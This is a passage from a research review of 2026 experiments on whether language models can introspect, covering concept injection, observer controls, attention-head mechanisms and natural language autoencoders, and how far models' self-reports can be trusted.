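Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection in the strong sense must require both privileged access and what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review, but that alone isn't introspection.

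Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition, because the text is the same with and without the vector. But in Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together, so a model could answer correctly by detecting either one. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims with a condition they call "gaslight". They changed no activations, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

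Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of a fair number of detections and few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also often reported an injected thought after the obsessive prompt. The researchers then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been changed, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the pattern but failed when given the three options.

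These errors show that the models' reports don't specifically track interventions on their activations, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models monitor themselves. An instruction to be obsessed with sushi also changes a model's activations, and a model with only two answers available might reasonably choose "injected thought". A person can notice that she feels anxious without knowing whether the cause is the news or a drug. Singh and colleagues similarly concede that a monitor could represent a state without identifying where it came from. They also couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, since adding vectors requires access to a model's activations.

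### Matching a model's reports without looking inside it

In the other kind of test that Singh and colleagues examined, a model has to predict labels derived from its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's hidden states, and had it label new sentences. It did well, but some of the labels followed the difference between ethical and unethical actions, which anyone could tell from the sentences. When Singh and colleagues instead derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the most common label.

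They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A model had learned that the capital of France is Paris, for example, but the prompt contained evidence for Rome. The researchers used the activations to measure how strongly the model held each belief, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome":

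| Belief whose strength is predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

This is an observer control in which the observer doesn't see the conflict. The tie means that the original results aren't evidence of privileged access. As with people, it doesn't show that the model used the same cues as the observer, and the classifier could learn from several hundred examples while the model had 30. The failure with arbitrary labels isn't strong evidence against privileged access either, because a model might be able to report states that it uses and still fail on a direction that plays no part in anything it does.

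*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the cues in the text from a related test of whether models can control their states. A model had to write the same sentence on every one of 50 turns. After each turn it received a score calculated from its activations, such as how positive they made the sentence appear, but it wasn't told what the score measured. Four models showed no reliable ability to raise the score. Some settings produced significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent.

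### Detecting a thought and guessing "apple"

Lindsey scored detecting an injection and naming it together. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored them separately in two large open models, using 821 concepts. The rates depended heavily on the layer where they added the vector:

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
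|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

At the layer where Llama did best, it named the right concept in only about two fifths of the trials in which it detected something. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The wrong guesses were generally concrete, pleasant words, and their meanings showed no relation to the injected concepts.

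Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is odd without having access to what it is. On their account, a model names the right concept because the vector is still pushing it to talk about that concept. Lindsey likewise thinks that naming the concept is unsurprising once the model has noticed the injection. Lederman and Mahowald support their account with the finding that models named the concept correctly much less often when the vector was no longer added by the time they replied. They also had the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%, while its detection rate rose by at most about 11 percentage points at any layer.

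The wrong guesses can't show how the model identified the concept in the trials where it succeeded, because they come from trials where it failed. Studies that swap photographs have the same problem, because the people who remember their choice best drop out of the comparison. The experiment that stopped the vector early is better evidence because it changes how the model arrives at the correct names.

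Even the detections are hard to interpret, because at many layers Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had itself. At one of the better layers, with the vector at its highest strength, it claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the vector seems to do more than make it say yes to strange questions.

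Models may also detect injections that they deny. When the two models answered "no", their middle layers often still favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as on trials without an injection, and later layers suppressed this. Consistent with this, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, improved detection by 75% on new concepts by training a single added vector, without increasing false alarms. They also found that detecting an injection and identifying it depend on different mechanisms in different layers. Base models lacked the ability, which arose from training on pairs of better and worse answers but not from training on example answers alone.

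### From noticing a change to reporting where it is

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the components that turn an injected vector into a report. They gave three small models a text with ten labelled positions and added a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the changed position or answer "none". Zou and colleagues looked only at its first word, so it couldn't use its own reply as a clue. These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

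| Model | Found the changed position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing would find the right position 10% of the time. The models achieved these rates under favourable conditions, since the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The ability is also fragile. When the researchers labelled the positions with digits in a random order, Llama wrongly reported a change in 87% of the unchanged texts.

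The researchers then looked at attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They swapped the outputs of selected heads between runs with and without an injection, and found that 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change at all, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports. For example, if the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at position 3 and the router heads' outputs came from one at position 7, the model would usually answer 7. If the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the model mostly stopped reporting a position, even when the router heads' outputs still carried a position.

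This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, because changing specific parts of the model changes the reports in predictable ways. But the task doesn't test whether the model can identify the concept, and a model that can report a change at position 7 may be no better at that than the models that guessed "apple".

### What would decide between monitoring and anomaly detection

Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can also be introspection. Following Lindsey's criteria, they count a model as introspecting when it detects a change in its own activations, as long as the change causes the report through the model's internal processing and the model does more than translate the change directly into words. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent the change as a fact about its own processing. Part of this disagreement is about what "introspection" should mean, which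 no experiment can settle.

The gate heads might respond only to unusually large activations, like the simple program that Singh and colleagues describe. Zou's results count against the crudest version of this, because adding random vectors of the same size left the models' accuracy below chance. Putting the concept words into the text, without any injection, didn't produce accurate reports either. Neither control is as demanding as the obsessive prompt, so an obvious next step is to test whether the gate heads respond to that prompt as they do to an injected vector.

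Singh and colleagues also suggest looking at how the rest of the model uses the signal. If the gate heads represent that processing is abnormal, they should respond to various kinds of abnormality, and the model should use them for more than answering questions about injections. For example, it might become less confident in a sum it worked out while a vector was disturbing its processing. If the detector affected only the answer to "do you detect an injected thought?", there would be no reason to call it monitoring.

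### Which states a model can put into words

A model may be able to report some of its states and not others. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal. In Zou's experiments, models most accurately located the concepts that produced the strongest responses in the gate heads. Zou and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which characterises the representations that models can verbalise. If a model can't verbalise some of its representations, its failure to mention a consideration is weak evidence that the consideration played no part in its decision.

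Researchers can try to get around this by training a separate system to put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such systems at Anthropic in 2026 and called them natural language autoencoders. Each uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short English description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation. The researchers train both copies to make the recreated activation as close as possible to the original, and measure the result by the share of variation they recover:

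share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the recreated activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

For three Claude models, the share was about 0.6 to 0.8, with each autoencoder covering a single layer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a high score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a model is choosing between two flats, and an activation represents that flat B is expensive. The descriptions "B has a high rent" and "rejecting B because of its high rent" might allow equally good reconstructions. Only the second makes a claim about the standard the model decides by, and training doesn't check that claim.

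Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did check some descriptions in other ways. In one case, a model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the autoencoder described its activations as a plan to end the line on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, recreated an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. In another case, a model ignored a tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. The description attributed this to a stored answer, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported that explanation.

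Šekrst and Geld accept that such interventions can show that a state affects behaviour, but they doubt that this confirms the rest of the description. In a further experiment, the researchers edited a description so that the model would be penalised for even numbers instead of rewarded, and the model's outputs changed. The edit would have the same effect whether the state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to write certain numbers. Anthropic itself reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for independent support before relying on them.

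### From a planted word to a decision standard

Most of these experiments concern a single, briefly active concept. A decision weight is harder to report because it is a relation between an attribute and many possible choices. A model could detect "rent" in its activations without detecting whether rent counts for or against a flat, or how much. Lindsey leaves to future work whether models can detect injected preferences or behavioural tendencies.

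He does cite one earlier result about rules, in which Laine and colleagues gave models situations where two decision rules could apply equally well and asked which one they would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance. Together with the addition example, this suggests that models are poor at reporting how they reach an answer, even if they can sometimes report a concept that is active while they do so. The closest evidence to the contrary comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who found that the parts of a model that matter for choosing overlap with those that matter for reporting a trained preference, but their result concerns a lasting preference.

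Concept injection could be adapted to test a standard directly. An experimenter could add a vector that makes a model favour cheap flats while it compares them, measure the effect on its fitted weights, and then ask the model how much rent had mattered. The vector would have to be off during the report, since it might otherwise make the model talk about rent regardless of what its choices had depended on. The experimenter would also have to replace the model's choices in the text with a neutral word, so that it couldn't infer its standard from them. To report the change, the model would have to use its earlier activations, as Opus 4.1 seems to do when it says it didn't intend a word. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that this would be difficult, since models rarely named even a single concept once the vector was gone.
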